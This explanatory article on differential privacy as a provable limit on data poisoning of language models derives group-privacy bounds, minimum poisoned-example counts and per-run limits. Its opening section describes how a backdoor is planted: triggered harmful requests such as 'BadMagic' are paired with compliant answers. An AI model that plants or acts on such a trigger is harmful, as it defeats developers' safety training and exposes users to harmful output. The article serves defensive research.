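# Differential privacy as a bound on how poisoned training data can change a language model's text

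## Poisoned data, backdoors and the definition of differential privacy

A randomized computation is differentially private if changing one record in its input can raise or lower the probability of any result only by a limited factor. Computer scientists introduced this condition in 2006 to protect people whose details are in statistical databases, and engineers now train machine-learning models under it. The condition also limits the effect of data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with a model's training data, because the tampering changes records in the sense of the definition. When the model is a large language model, the attacker aims to change the text it produces.

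### What a poisoner tries to change

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a longer continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. If a model assigns probability 0.9 to the first token of a three-token refusal, 0.8 to the second and 0.95 to the third, the whole refusal has probability 0.684. Software generates an answer by drawing tokens at random with these probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to a refusal one time and compliance the next.

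Training sets the probabilities. For a prompt x and a desired answer with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the standard loss, which *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) gives for fine-tuning, is

−Σ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁).

The loss is large when the model gave the desired tokens low probabilities, and training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss. Each training example therefore pushes up the probability of its answer after its prompt. A person who can write some of the examples can choose some of the answers that training makes more likely, and the prompts they follow.

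Data poisoning means adding, altering or removing training examples to change what the trained model does. Developers need so much data that they collect much of it from anonymous and unverified sources on the web. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) points out that an outsider can post corrupted material online and wait for the harvesting software to collect it. Outside contractors often supply the smaller datasets for fine-tuning, the later stage that turns a raw model into an assistant. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) notes that an attacker could infiltrate these datasets too, though researchers have studied less how practical this would be.

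Some poisoning attacks aim to make a model worse in general, while a backdoor attack plants a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a chosen trigger. Suppose a chatbot's developers want it to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker chooses the made-up word "BadMagic" as the trigger, as in *On the Privacy of LLMs*. The attacker supplies harmful requests that contain the word, each paired with a compliant answer, and similar requests without the word, each paired with a refusal. Because the word almost never occurs in natural text, the easiest way for training to reduce the loss is to link the trigger to compliance, whatever the rest of the prompt contains. The trained model then refuses to explain how to hack a website unless the request includes "BadMagic". *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) compares such a trigger to "sudo",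 the command that gives a user administrator rights on many computers, because one word unlocks harmful answers to any prompt.

Researchers score a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of triggered test prompts on which the model does what the attacker wanted. They also check that the model behaves normally on other prompts, because an owner would notice a general decline. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes small question-answering models in which a working backdoor has a success rate near 1.00, while accuracy on ordinary prompts stays at about 0.88, the same as before. Ordinary testing would reveal the backdoor only if a tester guessed the trigger. The attacker wants to raise the probability of compliance from near 0 to near 1 on triggered prompts and leave the model's behavior on all other prompts unchanged.

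### Neighbouring datasets

Limiting the influence of one example first requires defining what it means for two datasets to differ by one example. Such datasets are called neighbours, and there is more than one convention in the literature for defining them.

Under the add-or-remove convention, two datasets are identical except that one has a single extra example. Under the replacement convention, they have the same size, and one example in the first is replaced by any other example in the second. Replacement is the bigger change, since it amounts to one removal and one addition. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a sum of numbers between −1 and 1. Adding or removing a number moves the sum by at most 1, but replacing a −1 with a 1 moves it by 2. A variant called zero-out replaces the example with a blank, and *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) treats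 it as comparable to add-or-remove.

*Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2006), which introduced the definition, used the replacement convention. The 2016 journal version moved to add-or-remove, which is now the usual choice in deep learning. The distinction matters in practice for poisoning, because a person who posts a new web page adds an example, while a person who edits a page the developer was going to collect anyway replaces one.

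### The definition, pure and approximate

Let M be a randomized training procedure, D and D′ any two neighbouring datasets, and S any set of possible outcomes. M satisfies pure differential privacy with parameter ε (epsilon) if, in every such case,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

This means that changing one example multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most exp(ε). Either dataset can be D, so the change also divides a probability by at most exp(ε). When ε is small, one example has little effect on the probabilities, and when ε = 0, the data have no effect on them.

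The datasets are fixed, so the probabilities refer only to chance inside the training procedure, such as random noise. A procedure without any randomness cannot meet the condition unless it ignores its data. Otherwise, for some dataset, changing one example would move an outcome's probability from 1 to 0, and 1 is not within any finite factor of 0.

Dwork and colleagues use an old survey technique as their first example. People answer an embarrassing yes-or-no question truthfully with probability 3/4 and give the opposite answer with probability 1/4. If one person's true answer changes from no to yes, the probability of a recorded yes for that person rises from 25% to 75%. That is a factor of 3, so the survey satisfies the definition with ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. Each recorded answer is unreliable, but an analyst can still estimate the overall share of true yes answers because the probability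 of a false answer is known.

The definition also covers text sampled from a language model, because anything computed from the trained model without going back to the data has the same guarantee. Suppose that training on the clean data and then sampling one answer to a request containing the trigger gives compliance with probability 0.1%. If ε = 1, the factor e^ε is about 2.72, so changing one training example can raise that probability to at most 0.27% or lower it to no less than 0.037%.

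The limit weakens quickly as ε grows. Ponomareva and colleagues report that simple database statistics typically use an ε below 1, while deep learning usually accepts values up to 10. At ε = 10 the factor is about 22,000, and multiplying it by 0.1% gives about 22. Since a probability can't exceed 1, the inequality rules out nothing in this example, even when only one record changes.

Most private training satisfies a somewhat weaker condition, approximate differential privacy, which has a second parameter δ (delta):

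Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Changing one training example can now multiply the probability of an outcome by up to exp(ε) and then add up to δ. With ε = 1 and δ = one in a million, the upper bound in the example rises from 0.2718% to 0.2719%, which is negligible. But δ is the same for every outcome, so it matters more when the outcome was very unlikely to begin with.

The usual advice is to keep δ far below 1/n for a dataset of n records. Ponomareva and colleagues explain this with a worst case in which each record has probability δ of being fully revealed. With a million records and δ at one in a million, one record would be exposed on average. The formula also allows a milder failure, in which the factor exp(ε) does not quite hold but a slightly larger one does. The Gaussian noise in common training methods produces this milder failure.

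These numbers depend considerably on which datasets count as neighbours. *Beyond Membership* (Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard conversion, in which a guarantee of (ε, δ) for adding or removing an example implies one of (2ε, (1 + exp(ε))δ) for replacing an example. In the running example, with ε = 1 under add-or-remove, the ceiling for an attacker who rewrites one existing example is 0.74% instead of 0.27%. Most software libraries for private training report the add-or-remove figure. Pradhan and colleagues also built attacks to infer which of two versions of a record was used in training. The leakage they measured exceeded the add-or-remove guarantee but was consistent with the replacement guarantee. The extra allowance for replacement therefore reflects leakage that can occur in practice, and anyone who quotes an ε against poisoning has to state whether it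 covers adding or removing an example, or replacing one.

### How DP-SGD limits the influence of one example

The standard way to train a neural network with differential privacy is DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent). *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) described the version that most libraries now implement. DP-SGD modifies ordinary training, which repeatedly takes a small batch of examples, computes how to change the parameters to reduce the loss on that batch, and makes a small change in that direction. One step of DP-SGD works as follows.

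1. Sample a batch. Each of the N training examples enters with the same small probability q, independently of the others.
2. Compute a gradient for each example in the batch separately, and clip it. The gradient g is a list of numbers, one per parameter, that gives the direction in which this example's loss rises fastest. If its length ‖g‖ exceeds a fixed limit C, the procedure shrinks it to length C by dividing it by ‖g‖/C. A shorter gradient stays as it is.
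3. Add up the clipped gradients.
4. Add random noise to the sum. Every coordinate receives an independent draw from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation σC, where σ is the noise level.
5. Divide by the expected batch size and move the parameters a small distance in the opposite direction.

Ordinary training doesn't limit the length of a gradient, so a strange or deliberately crafted document could produce a very long one. Clipping shortens any gradient longer than C to length C. With C = 1, a gradient of length 50 enters the sum with length 1. The procedure clips each example's gradient before averaging because otherwise one huge gradient could still determine the direction of the whole step. Adding or removing an example therefore shifts the sum by at most C. Replacing an example can shift the sum by as much as 2C if the new gradient points the opposite way.

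The noise is necessary because even a small shift would be visible in an exact sum. Consider the sum along the direction of one example's clipped gradient, measured from the total of all the others. Without the example, its noisy value follows a bell curve centred on 0. Adding the example moves the centre to C. At a point s standard deviations from 0, on the side towards C, the curve with the example is exp(s/σ − 1/(2σ²)) times as high as the curve without it. For σ = 4, this factor is about 1.24 at one standard deviation and 3.4 at five. The factor has no upper limit, since s can be arbitrarily large, but noise alone lands beyond five standard deviations on that side less than once in three million draws. Because of these rare draws, DP-SGD provides approximate rather than pure differential privacy.

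Training takes thousands of steps, and each one adds to the total influence that an example may have. Random sampling reduces this influence because an example has no direct effect on a step whose batch does not contain it. Privacy accounting then combines the steps into one ε and δ for the whole run. Abadi and colleagues consider a run with batches of 1% of the data, σ = 4, 10,000 steps and δ = 10⁻⁵. Their accounting method gives ε ≈ 1.26, while the best earlier theorem gives ε ≈ 9.34. For one changed example, these correspond to factors of about 3.5 and 11,400. The training run is the same in both cases, so a reported ε is an upper limit that depends on the accounting method as well as on the noise.

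DP-SGD takes a lot of computation because it needs a separate gradient for every example, and the noise reduces accuracy somewhat. It still works for language models. Google used it for the entire pretraining of *VaultGemma* (2025), which has a billion parameters.

### Why a privacy definition bears on poisoning

The inequality holds for every pair of neighbouring datasets, whatever the reason they differ. A patient who withdraws a medical record and an attacker who inserts a document full of triggers each change one record. DP-SGD clips the malicious document's gradient like any other, so the document does not have to be detected. Abadi and colleagues already allowed for an adversary who controls some or even all of the remaining training data, because one record should stay private even then.

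Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, turned this observation into a defence. Their attacker may alter, add or delete up to k items in the training set. The attacker knows the whole training set and the learning algorithm, including the distribution of the noise, but not which noise values the training run will draw. They proved limits on how far such an attacker can push the expected result, and the limits weaken as k grows. The guarantee does not cover an attacker who can change the training code or see the noise in advance.

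Privacy measures can also weaken security. Goldblum and colleagues cite work on systems that collect data or model updates from many users and apply privacy protection before the central server sees them. Malicious participants can manipulate their contributions before the protection is applied, and the protection then helps to hide the manipulation. The case for differential privacy as a defence is strongest when a trusted developer holds the data and runs the private training.

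The limit for one example has to be extended to cover an attack, because poisoners use many examples. Souly and colleagues needed 250 documents to plant a simple backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters. In the simplest case, the factor for k examples is exp(kε), which grows exponentially with k. If an attacker controls k training examples and the developer trains with a known ε and δ, how probable can the attacker's chosen text become, and is that limit ever low enough to rule out a working backdoor?

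## How the bound for k poisoned examples is derived

The bound for k poisoned examples comes from making the attacker's changes one at a time and applying the definition of differential privacy to each. The algebra is simplest for pure differential privacy, where δ = 0. DP-SGD has a small positive δ, which adds a term to the bound.

### One change at a time

The attacker turns the clean dataset D₀ into the poisoned dataset Dₖ by making k changes. Applying these changes one at a time gives a chain of k + 1 datasets, from D₀ to Dₖ, in which each dataset is a neighbour of the next. For example, if the attacker adds three documents, D₁ contains the first, D₂ the first two, and D₃ all three.

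Let S be any set of possible trained models. For the first two datasets in the chain, the definition gives

Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) · Pr[M(D₀) ∈ S].

It also applies to D₂ and D₁. Substituting the first inequality into the second gives

Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) · Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ exp(2ε) · Pr[M(D₀) ∈ S].

Every further step contributes another factor of exp(ε), so after k steps

Pr[M(Dₖ) ∈ S] ≤ exp(kε) · Pr[M(D₀) ∈ S].

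This result is called group privacy because it was meant to protect small groups of people, such as families. Vadhan (2017) proves it in *The Complexity of Differential Privacy* with this chain, which computer scientists call a hybrid argument. *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020) notes that group privacy also gives guarantees against poisoning attacks that add several data points.

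The intermediate datasets exist only in the proof, so nobody has to train a model on them, and the changes can be made in any order. The bound still holds if the attacker writes all k documents to reinforce one another, because the definition applies to every pair of neighbouring datasets, whatever the examples contain. It also holds however much computing power the attacker uses to design them, since the inequality depends only on the randomness in training.

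The count k must treat changes to the training data by the same convention that defines ε. Suppose an attacker edits 20 web pages that the developer was already going to collect. Under an add-or-remove guarantee, each edit is one removal and one addition, so k = 40 and the exponent is 40ε. Converting the guarantee to the replacement convention doubles ε and makes k = 20, so the exponent is still 40ε.

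### From trained models to generated text

The outcome considered so far is a trained model, but the attacker wants the model to produce a particular kind of text. The guarantee extends to that text through post-processing, the rule that anything computed from the trained model alone has the same guarantee as the training.

Suppose the software generates text without randomness, so each trained model gives exactly one answer to a given prompt. The definition limits the probability of every set of models, including the set of models that comply with the prompt. Real software draws tokens at random, but it could draw all its random numbers before loading the model. The argument for a fixed answer then applies to each possible draw with the same factor, and averaging over the draws leaves that factor unchanged. Vadhan's proof generalizes this argument by treating a randomized computation as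 a random choice among deterministic ones.

Let p₀ be the starting probability of a behaviour, meaning its probability on a given prompt when the developer trains on the clean data and then samples an answer. Let pₖ be the same probability after the attacker has changed k examples. Then

pₖ ≤ exp(kε) · p₀.

The behaviour can be one exact sentence or a large collection of texts, such as every answer that a human judge would call compliance. The same factor applies to both, because if the probability of each text grows at most 148-fold, so does their total probability.

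The prompt can be anything too, including one with a trigger the developer has never seen. The inequality compares the clean and poisoned training runs on the same prompt, and the same factor applies to every prompt, although p₀ may differ between prompts.

The factor exp(kε) does not depend on the length of the answer. The training data influence the text only through the model, which is trained once, so the factor applies once to a whole 500-token answer rather than to each token. Poisoning can shift many of the conditional token probabilities, but the probability of the complete answer, averaged over training runs, grows by a factor of at most exp(kε).

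Methods that use sensitive data during generation don't have this advantage. *How to DP-fy Your Data* contrasts private fine-tuning with private inference, where the privacy loss grows with the number of tokens generated. In *InvisibleInk* (2025), for example, the model uses a batch of sensitive reference texts to choose each token. The total privacy loss is proportional to the maximum number of tokens, so it is ten times as large with a limit of 1,000 tokens as with a limit of 100, if the other settings are the same.

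Repeated queries work the same way as longer answers. A transcript of 1,000 questions and answers is one outcome computed from the model, even if each question depends on the previous answers. The factor for the transcript is still exp(kε), but the probability after clean training may be larger. If each of 1,000 attempts has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer after clean training, the chance of at least one harmful answer is at most one in a thousand. With ε = 0.1 and k = 50, the factor is 148, so poisoning could raise that chance to at most 14.8%.

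In the post-processing rule, "alone" means that the later computation may not access the original private input except through the private output (*DP-MIND*, 2026). A chatbot that searches its training documents and copies passages into its answers breaks this condition, since a poisoned document could reach the user without passing through the private training step. Further training on the same documents without differential privacy also breaks it.

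*Synthesizing Privacy-Preserving Text Data via Finetuning without Finetuning Billion-Scale LLMs* (2025) uses the post-processing property to show that a synthetic dataset has the same differential privacy guarantee as the model that generated it. If a developer trains a second model only on that dataset, the factor exp(kε) for k poisoned examples in the original data also applies to the second model, even if its own training is not private.

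### The floor and the cap

Poisoning can also suppress a behaviour that the developer wants. Since either end of the chain can be the starting point, the inequality also holds in reverse:

pₖ ≥ exp(−kε) · p₀.

With ε = 0.1 and k = 10, exp(−kε) is about 0.37, so a refusal that has a probability of 99.9% after clean training must keep a probability of at least about 37%. Bounding the probability of not refusing gives a much tighter result. That probability starts at 0.1% and can rise by a factor of at most exp(kε), about 2.72, to 0.27%, so refusal must keep a probability of at least about 99.73%.

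The same step, from a behaviour to its absence, improves the upper limit. The probability that a behaviour does not occur starts at 1 − p₀ and cannot fall below exp(−kε)(1 − p₀). The behaviour itself can have only the remaining probability. Combining both limits gives the cap, which is the largest probability that pure differential privacy allows after poisoning:

cap = min( exp(kε) · p₀, 1 − exp(−kε)(1 − p₀) ).

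If a behaviour starts at 50% and kε = 1, the first expression gives 136%, which excludes nothing, and the second gives 81.6%. The first expression is usually smaller for rare behaviours, and the two are equal when p₀ = 1/(exp(kε) + 1). The survey of embarrassing questions meets this condition, since ε = ln 3 and a recorded yes starts with a probability of 25%. Both expressions then give 75%, which is the actual probability after one person's true answer changes, so a real mechanism can reach the bound.

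Similar pairs of limits appear in certificates for classifiers. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) compares the lowest probability an attack could give the leading label with the highest it could give the runner-up. If the first is larger, no attack within the budget can change the predicted label. For example, if the two labels have probabilities of 90% and 5% before the attack and kε = 1, the leading label keeps at least 73% and the runner-up reaches at most 14%. A classifier that always outputs the most probable label would therefore still make the same prediction. But a chatbot samples its answers, so a harmful answer with a probability of 14% would appear in about one conversation in seven.

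Under pure differential privacy the cap stays below 1 whenever p₀ is below 1, and an impossible outcome stays impossible. Vadhan notes that this remains true even if every record in the dataset changes. But the cap can be so close to 1 that the bound is empty, meaning that it excludes nothing of interest. With ε = 0.1 this happens within a few hundred examples:

| Poisoned examples (k) | Factor exp(kε) | Cap if p₀ = 0.1% | Cap if p₀ = one in a million |
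|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7 | 0.27% | 0.00027% |
| 50 | 148 | 14.8% | 0.015% |
| 100 | 22,000 | 99.995% | 2.2% |
| 250 | 7 × 10¹⁰ | above 99.999999% | above 99.999999% |

For the behaviour that starts at 0.1%, the bound limits the probability at 50 poisoned examples but not at 100. At 100 examples, it still caps the rarer behaviour at 2.2%. At 250 examples, it no longer limits the probability of either behaviour.

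### The theorem for poisoning attacks

Ma, Zhu and Hsu were the first to state this inequality as a limit on data poisoning, in 2019, but the mathematics is older. In *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (2007), McSherry and Talwar studied auctions in which bidders might lie about how much they would pay, and described private mechanisms as "automatically resilient to coalitions". If t bidders coordinate false bids, the expected value of any non-negative function of the auction's outcome grows by a factor of at most exp(εt). The function can be the coalition's total benefit, so their theorem limits what the members gain by lying together. A poisoner who controls k documents corresponds to a coalition of k bidders.

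Ma and colleagues describe the attacker's aim with a cost function C, which assigns every possible trained model a number that the attacker wants to be low. If the attacker wants the model to have particular parameters, C can be half the squared distance from the trained parameters to the target. If the attacker wants chosen answers on certain test inputs, C can be the average loss on those answers. Because training is random, the attacker tries to minimize J, the average of C over the training noise.

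Their Theorem 1 has two cases. If D is the clean dataset and D̃ differs from it in at most k items, then

J(D̃) ≥ exp(−kε) · J(D) when C is never negative,

J(D̃) ≥ exp(kε) · J(D) when C is never positive.

In the first case, the attacker's best possible result is a cost of zero, and the theorem shows that poisoning cannot achieve it unless the cost was already zero. If the expected cost on clean data is 8, then with ε = 0.1 and ten poisoned items it stays above 2.9. In the second case, the attacker tries to push a negative cost further down, and poisoning can multiply its absolute value by at most exp(kε).

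The proof first handles a single changed item. Differential privacy limits probabilities, so the proof must express the expected cost in terms of them. The average of a non-negative quantity equals the area under the curve that shows, for each number a, the probability that the quantity exceeds a. The models with a cost above a form a set, so one changed item can multiply the probability of that set, which is the height of the curve at a, by at most exp(ε). The expected cost therefore changes by at most the same factor. Applying this result k times along the chain of datasets gives the theorem. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022) uses the same area argument to limit the average confidence of a classifier that many users train together.

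For generated text, let the cost C be the negative of the probability that the trained model shows the behaviour on the chosen prompt. C is never positive, and its average is −p₀ for clean training and −pₖ for poisoned training, so the second case of Theorem 1 becomes pₖ ≤ exp(kε) · p₀. If C is instead the probability that the model does not show the behaviour, the first case gives the other part of the cap. The two cases together give the whole bound for text, although Ma and colleagues wrote about learners in general and tested linear models.

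### The smallest attack that could succeed

Corollary 3 of the same paper answers the attacker's question of how many items are necessary. To divide a non-negative expected cost by τ, or to multiply the size of a negative one by τ, the attacker must modify at least

k ≥ (1/ε) · ln τ

items, rounded up to a whole number. With ε = 0.1, halving the cost requires at least 7 items, and reducing it a hundredfold requires at least 47.

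For text, τ is the ratio between the probability t that the attacker wants and the starting probability p₀. An attacker who wants to raise p₀ to t therefore needs at least

k ≥ ln(t/p₀) / ε

poisoned examples. The second part of the cap gives another requirement, k ≥ ln((1 − p₀)/(1 − t)) / ε. For a behaviour that starts below 50%, this is the stricter of the two only if t is above 1 − p₀. If p₀ is one in a million, the attacker would have to want a success probability above 99.9999% before it made a difference.

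The following minimum numbers are for an attacker who wants the behaviour to appear half of the time, so t = 0.5.

| Starting probability p₀ | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 40 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 in a million | 132 | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| 1 in a billion | 201 | 21 | 11 | 3 |

For a starting probability of one in a million, ln(t/p₀) is 13.12. Dividing by 0.1 gives 131.2, so an attacker with 131 or fewer poisoned examples cannot raise the probability to 50%. An attacker with 132 might be able to, but the inequality does not show that a working attack exists.

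The minimum number of poisoned examples depends much more on the privacy parameter ε than on how rare the behaviour is. Halving ε doubles the minimum, apart from rounding. Making the behaviour a thousand times rarer adds only 6.9/ε examples, which is 69 at ε = 0.1 and about 7 at ε = 1. How reliable the attacker wants the backdoor to be matters even less. At ε = 0.1 and a starting probability of one in a million, the minimum is 132 for a behaviour that appears half of the time and 139 for one that appears 99% of the time.

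A developer can also use the formula to choose ε, which must be below ln(t/p₀)/k to rule out an attack with k examples. For example, keeping the probability of a one-in-a-million behaviour below 50% against 100 poisoned examples requires an ε below about 0.131. At ε = 10, the upper end of what deep learning practitioners usually accept, the table has no entry above 3.

### Why the factor grows exponentially

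Every step of the proof multiplies by the largest factor that the definition allows. The bound therefore describes the worst case, in which each poisoned example raises the probability of the target behaviour as much as any example could, and no example is redundant or works against the others. Doubling k squares the factor, which is why it rises from 148 at 50 examples to 22,000 at 100.

*Privacy and Mechanism Design* (Pai and Roth, 2013) restates the result for coalitions and notes that the factor, e^(kε), is about 1 + kε when k is far below 1/ε. With ε = 0.1 and three examples, this approximation gives 1.3, close to the exact factor of 1.35. With 50 examples it gives 6, but the exact factor is 148. Extrapolating from a few changed examples therefore underestimates what the bound permits for a few dozen.

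The worst case in the proof can happen. Suppose a hospital publishes its number of patients with a certain disease after adding noise from a Laplace distribution, a standard choice for pure differential privacy. Vadhan explains that this noise suits the definition because its density falls by the same factor over every interval of a given length. For a count with ε = 0.1, the density falls by a factor of exp(0.1) for each additional patient above or below the true count.

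Suppose the true count is 100 and an attacker wants the published number to be at least 250. Without tampering, the probability of this is ½ · exp(−15), or about 1.5 in ten million. If the attacker inserts 100 invented patients with the disease, the count becomes 200 and the probability rises to ½ · exp(−5), or 0.34%. The ratio is exactly exp(10), about 22,000, which is the maximum the bound allows. With 50 more invented patients, for 150 in total, the probability reaches 50%, and the formula for the minimum k also gives 150. Because this mechanism reaches the bound, no one can prove a smaller factor than exp(kε) from ε alone.

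This bound is easy to confuse with the one for running k private computations on the same data, which can grow more slowly. If each computation has its own noise and the analyst accepts a small δ, the combined ε can grow in proportion to the square root of k. Vadhan explains that some of the results are evidence for one of two neighbouring datasets and some for the other, so part of the evidence cancels. In a poisoning attack, all k examples enter one dataset, and the attacker chooses them. Like the invented patients, they can all shift the result in the same direction, so their effects need not cancel.

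A set of k poisoned documents may not push a real language model this efficiently. The hospital's count goes up by one for each invented patient, but a network's response to its hundredth poisoned document depends on the training procedure and on what the first 99 have already changed. Ma and colleagues found that their attacks achieved less than the theorem permits. They suggest that one possible reason is that the theorem uses only the privacy property and not the details of how the learner works. If so, analyzing a specific training procedure could give a tighter limit than exp(kε).

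## What the bounded probability is a probability of

The starting probability p₀ and the poisoned probability pₖ both cover two random stages. Training uses random batches and noise to produce a model, and the software then samples an answer from that model. The cap limits how often the attacker's text would appear if the developer repeated both training and sampling many times. But a developer usually trains once and gives everyone the same model, so it matters how the probability is spread over the models that training could have produced.

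### An average over training runs

Let θ stand for the parameters of one trained model, and let p_θ(S | x) be the probability that this model answers prompt x with a text from the set S, such as all compliant answers. The probability in the bound is

P(S | x) = the mean of p_θ(S | x) over the models θ that training could produce,

where each model counts in proportion to how likely training is to produce it. For p₀ these are the models that could come from the clean data, and for pₖ the models that could come from the poisoned data.

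Very different situations can have the same mean. If the mean is 1%, every run might produce a model that complies with the triggered request 1% of the time, or 99 runs out of 100 might produce a model that never complies and one run a backdoored model that always does. A single request to a newly trained model has a 1% chance of success in both situations. But an attacker who sends 1,000 requests to the same model would get about ten compliant answers in the first situation and either none or 1,000 in the second.

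Differential privacy compares the distribution of models that clean training could produce with the distribution that poisoned training could produce. It does not pair each poisoned model with a clean one, so the bound does not limit how much any particular model changes. Even if the factor exp(kε) is only 2.72, a single poisoned run can produce a model with p_θ = 1, as long as such runs are rare enough.

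If the software generates text without randomness, p_θ is 0 or 1 for each model, and the mean is the share of runs that produce a misbehaving model.

Language models sometimes split into groups in this way. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) took a model with half a billion parameters, reset its last layers to random values and trained it further on news articles mixed with multiple-choice exam questions. They repeated this with 80 random seeds for each mixture. When exam questions made up 5% of the data, most models scored near 0% because they did not answer in the required format. Above 20%, all 80 models scored at least about 25%, the score expected from guessing. At 10%, they formed two clusters, one near 0% and one at 25% or more. More poisoned examples might likewise raise the share of runs that learn a backdoor, rather than making every model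 slightly worse.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that some abilities also appear abruptly and at random during training, in models of up to 410 million parameters. Rare words seem to be another source of variation. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel found that models trained from different seeds agree less about infrequent tokens than about frequent ones (*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, 2025). Attackers prefer rare triggers, but this study measured how models predict rare tokens, not how they answer prompts containing them.

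The evidence from actual backdoors is more mixed. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion parameters to detect prompts that try to hijack an AI system. The poisoned examples taught it to label such prompts harmless if they began with a reference to a particular technical standard. With 22 poisoned examples, the attack success rate averaged 69% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. If each run had learned the backdoor either completely or not at all, the standard deviation would have been at least 46 points. With 15 examples, the average was 31% and the standard deviation only 9 points, so all three runs had partly learned the backdoor.

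Lelle's random seed also determined which examples were poisoned, so some of this variation comes from the data. The bound averages only over the randomness in training, with the dataset fixed. None of these experiments used private training, and the noise in DP-SGD could make runs differ more or less than they did here.

### Bounding the chance of a backdoored model

Under pure differential privacy, the inequality for k poisoned examples holds for any set of trained models, which gives a stronger result than the limit on the average. Choose a rate t, such as 50%, and call a model backdoored if it shows the behaviour on the triggered prompt with probability t or more. Let q₀ be the probability that clean training produces such a model, and qₖ the probability that poisoned training does. Then

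qₖ ≤ exp(kε) · q₀.

This limits the chance that the developer's single training run ends with a backdoored model.

If q₀ is unknown, the cap on the average still limits qₖ. Every backdoored model contributes at least t to the average when it occurs, so the average is at least t · qₖ. The average cannot exceed the cap, and therefore

qₖ ≤ cap / t.

This step is Markov's inequality. Suppose that p₀ is one in a million and kε = 7, as when ε = 0.1 and the attacker adds 70 documents. The factor exp(7) is about 1,097, so the cap is about 0.11%. At most about 0.22% of training runs can then produce a model that misbehaves at least half the time on the triggered prompt. The limits for other rates are as follows.

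| Rate of misbehaviour on the triggered prompt (t) | Largest possible share of runs at or above this rate |
|---|---|
| 1% | 11% |
| 10% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 0.22% |
| 100% | 0.11% |

The rows are alternatives. If 0.11% of runs produce a model that always misbehaves on this prompt, those runs account for the whole average, so the models from all other runs must never misbehave on it.

Knowing q₀ could improve these limits a lot. A starting probability of one in a million could mean that nearly every clean model complies about once in a million attempts, and that only one clean training run in a billion produces a model that complies half the time. Then qₖ is at most about 1.1 in a million, 2,000 times lower than the 0.22% in the table. Poisoning could still raise the average to 0.11%, but nearly all the increase would have to come from models that comply less than half the time.

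The limits on sets of models imply the limit on the average, as in the proof by Ma and colleagues, but the limit on the average does not imply them.

The inequality for qₖ also gives a lower bound on the probability of the same outcome in clean runs. If kε = 7 and a backdoored model appears in one out of 1,000 poisoned runs, it must also appear in at least about one out of 1.1 million clean runs.

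The same argument works for attack success rates. A developer can define the set as all models that comply with at least 90% of 1,000 triggered requests. The chance that poisoned training produces such a model is at most exp(kε) times the average starting probability over those requests, divided by 0.9.

### The triggered prompt appears on both sides

The prompt x is the same in p₀ and pₖ. If the attacker's trigger is "BadMagic", p₀ is the probability that a model trained on clean data complies with a harmful request containing "BadMagic", not the same request without it. The two probabilities may be close for a made-up word, because training on clean data doesn't teach a model to treat the word as permission.

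Clean models' compliance rates with and without the trigger can differ considerably if the trigger has a meaning of its own. Suppose that clean models comply with a harmful request 0.1% of the time, but 20% of the time when the user adds that the answer is for a novel. If an attacker uses that sentence as the trigger, the bound applies to the 20% rate, and with kε = 1 poisoning can raise compliance to at most 54.4%. That is 544 times the rate for the original request, but a factor of 200 comes from the sentence and at most 2.72 from poisoning.

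A phrase can also change a model's behaviour to the attacker's disadvantage. Lelle's unpoisoned detector missed 5 of 60 hijacking attempts in their original form, but only 1 of 60 when the trigger preceded them. Comparing a poisoned model on triggered prompts with a clean model on ordinary prompts would therefore have used a baseline miss rate of 8.3% instead of 1.7%.

*RAB* (Weber, Xu and colleagues, 2020) uses the same comparison to defend image classifiers. Its certificate guarantees that an image, even one that contains the trigger, gets the same label whether or not the training data contained the backdoor patterns. An attacker then gains nothing from planting the patterns, even if the trigger alone can confuse the classifier.

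Other certificates compare the model's output on a clean prompt before poisoning with its output on a triggered prompt after poisoning. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* requires that the prediction stay the same when the attacker changes both the training data and the test input, and criticizes Weber and colleagues' definition for leaving out such joint changes. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) also allows both. It separately limits how many training examples the attacker can corrupt, how much each example and its label can change, and how much the test image can change.

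Joint certificates are broader in scope, but they have to limit how much the trigger changes the input, and they rely on random noise in the input as well as in training. Limiting the change makes sense for images, where altering a few pixels should not turn a cat into a dog. In a text prompt, however, a few extra words can change what the user is asking for, and so what the answer should be. The bound from differential privacy needs no limit on the trigger, because both sides of the bound use the same prompt.

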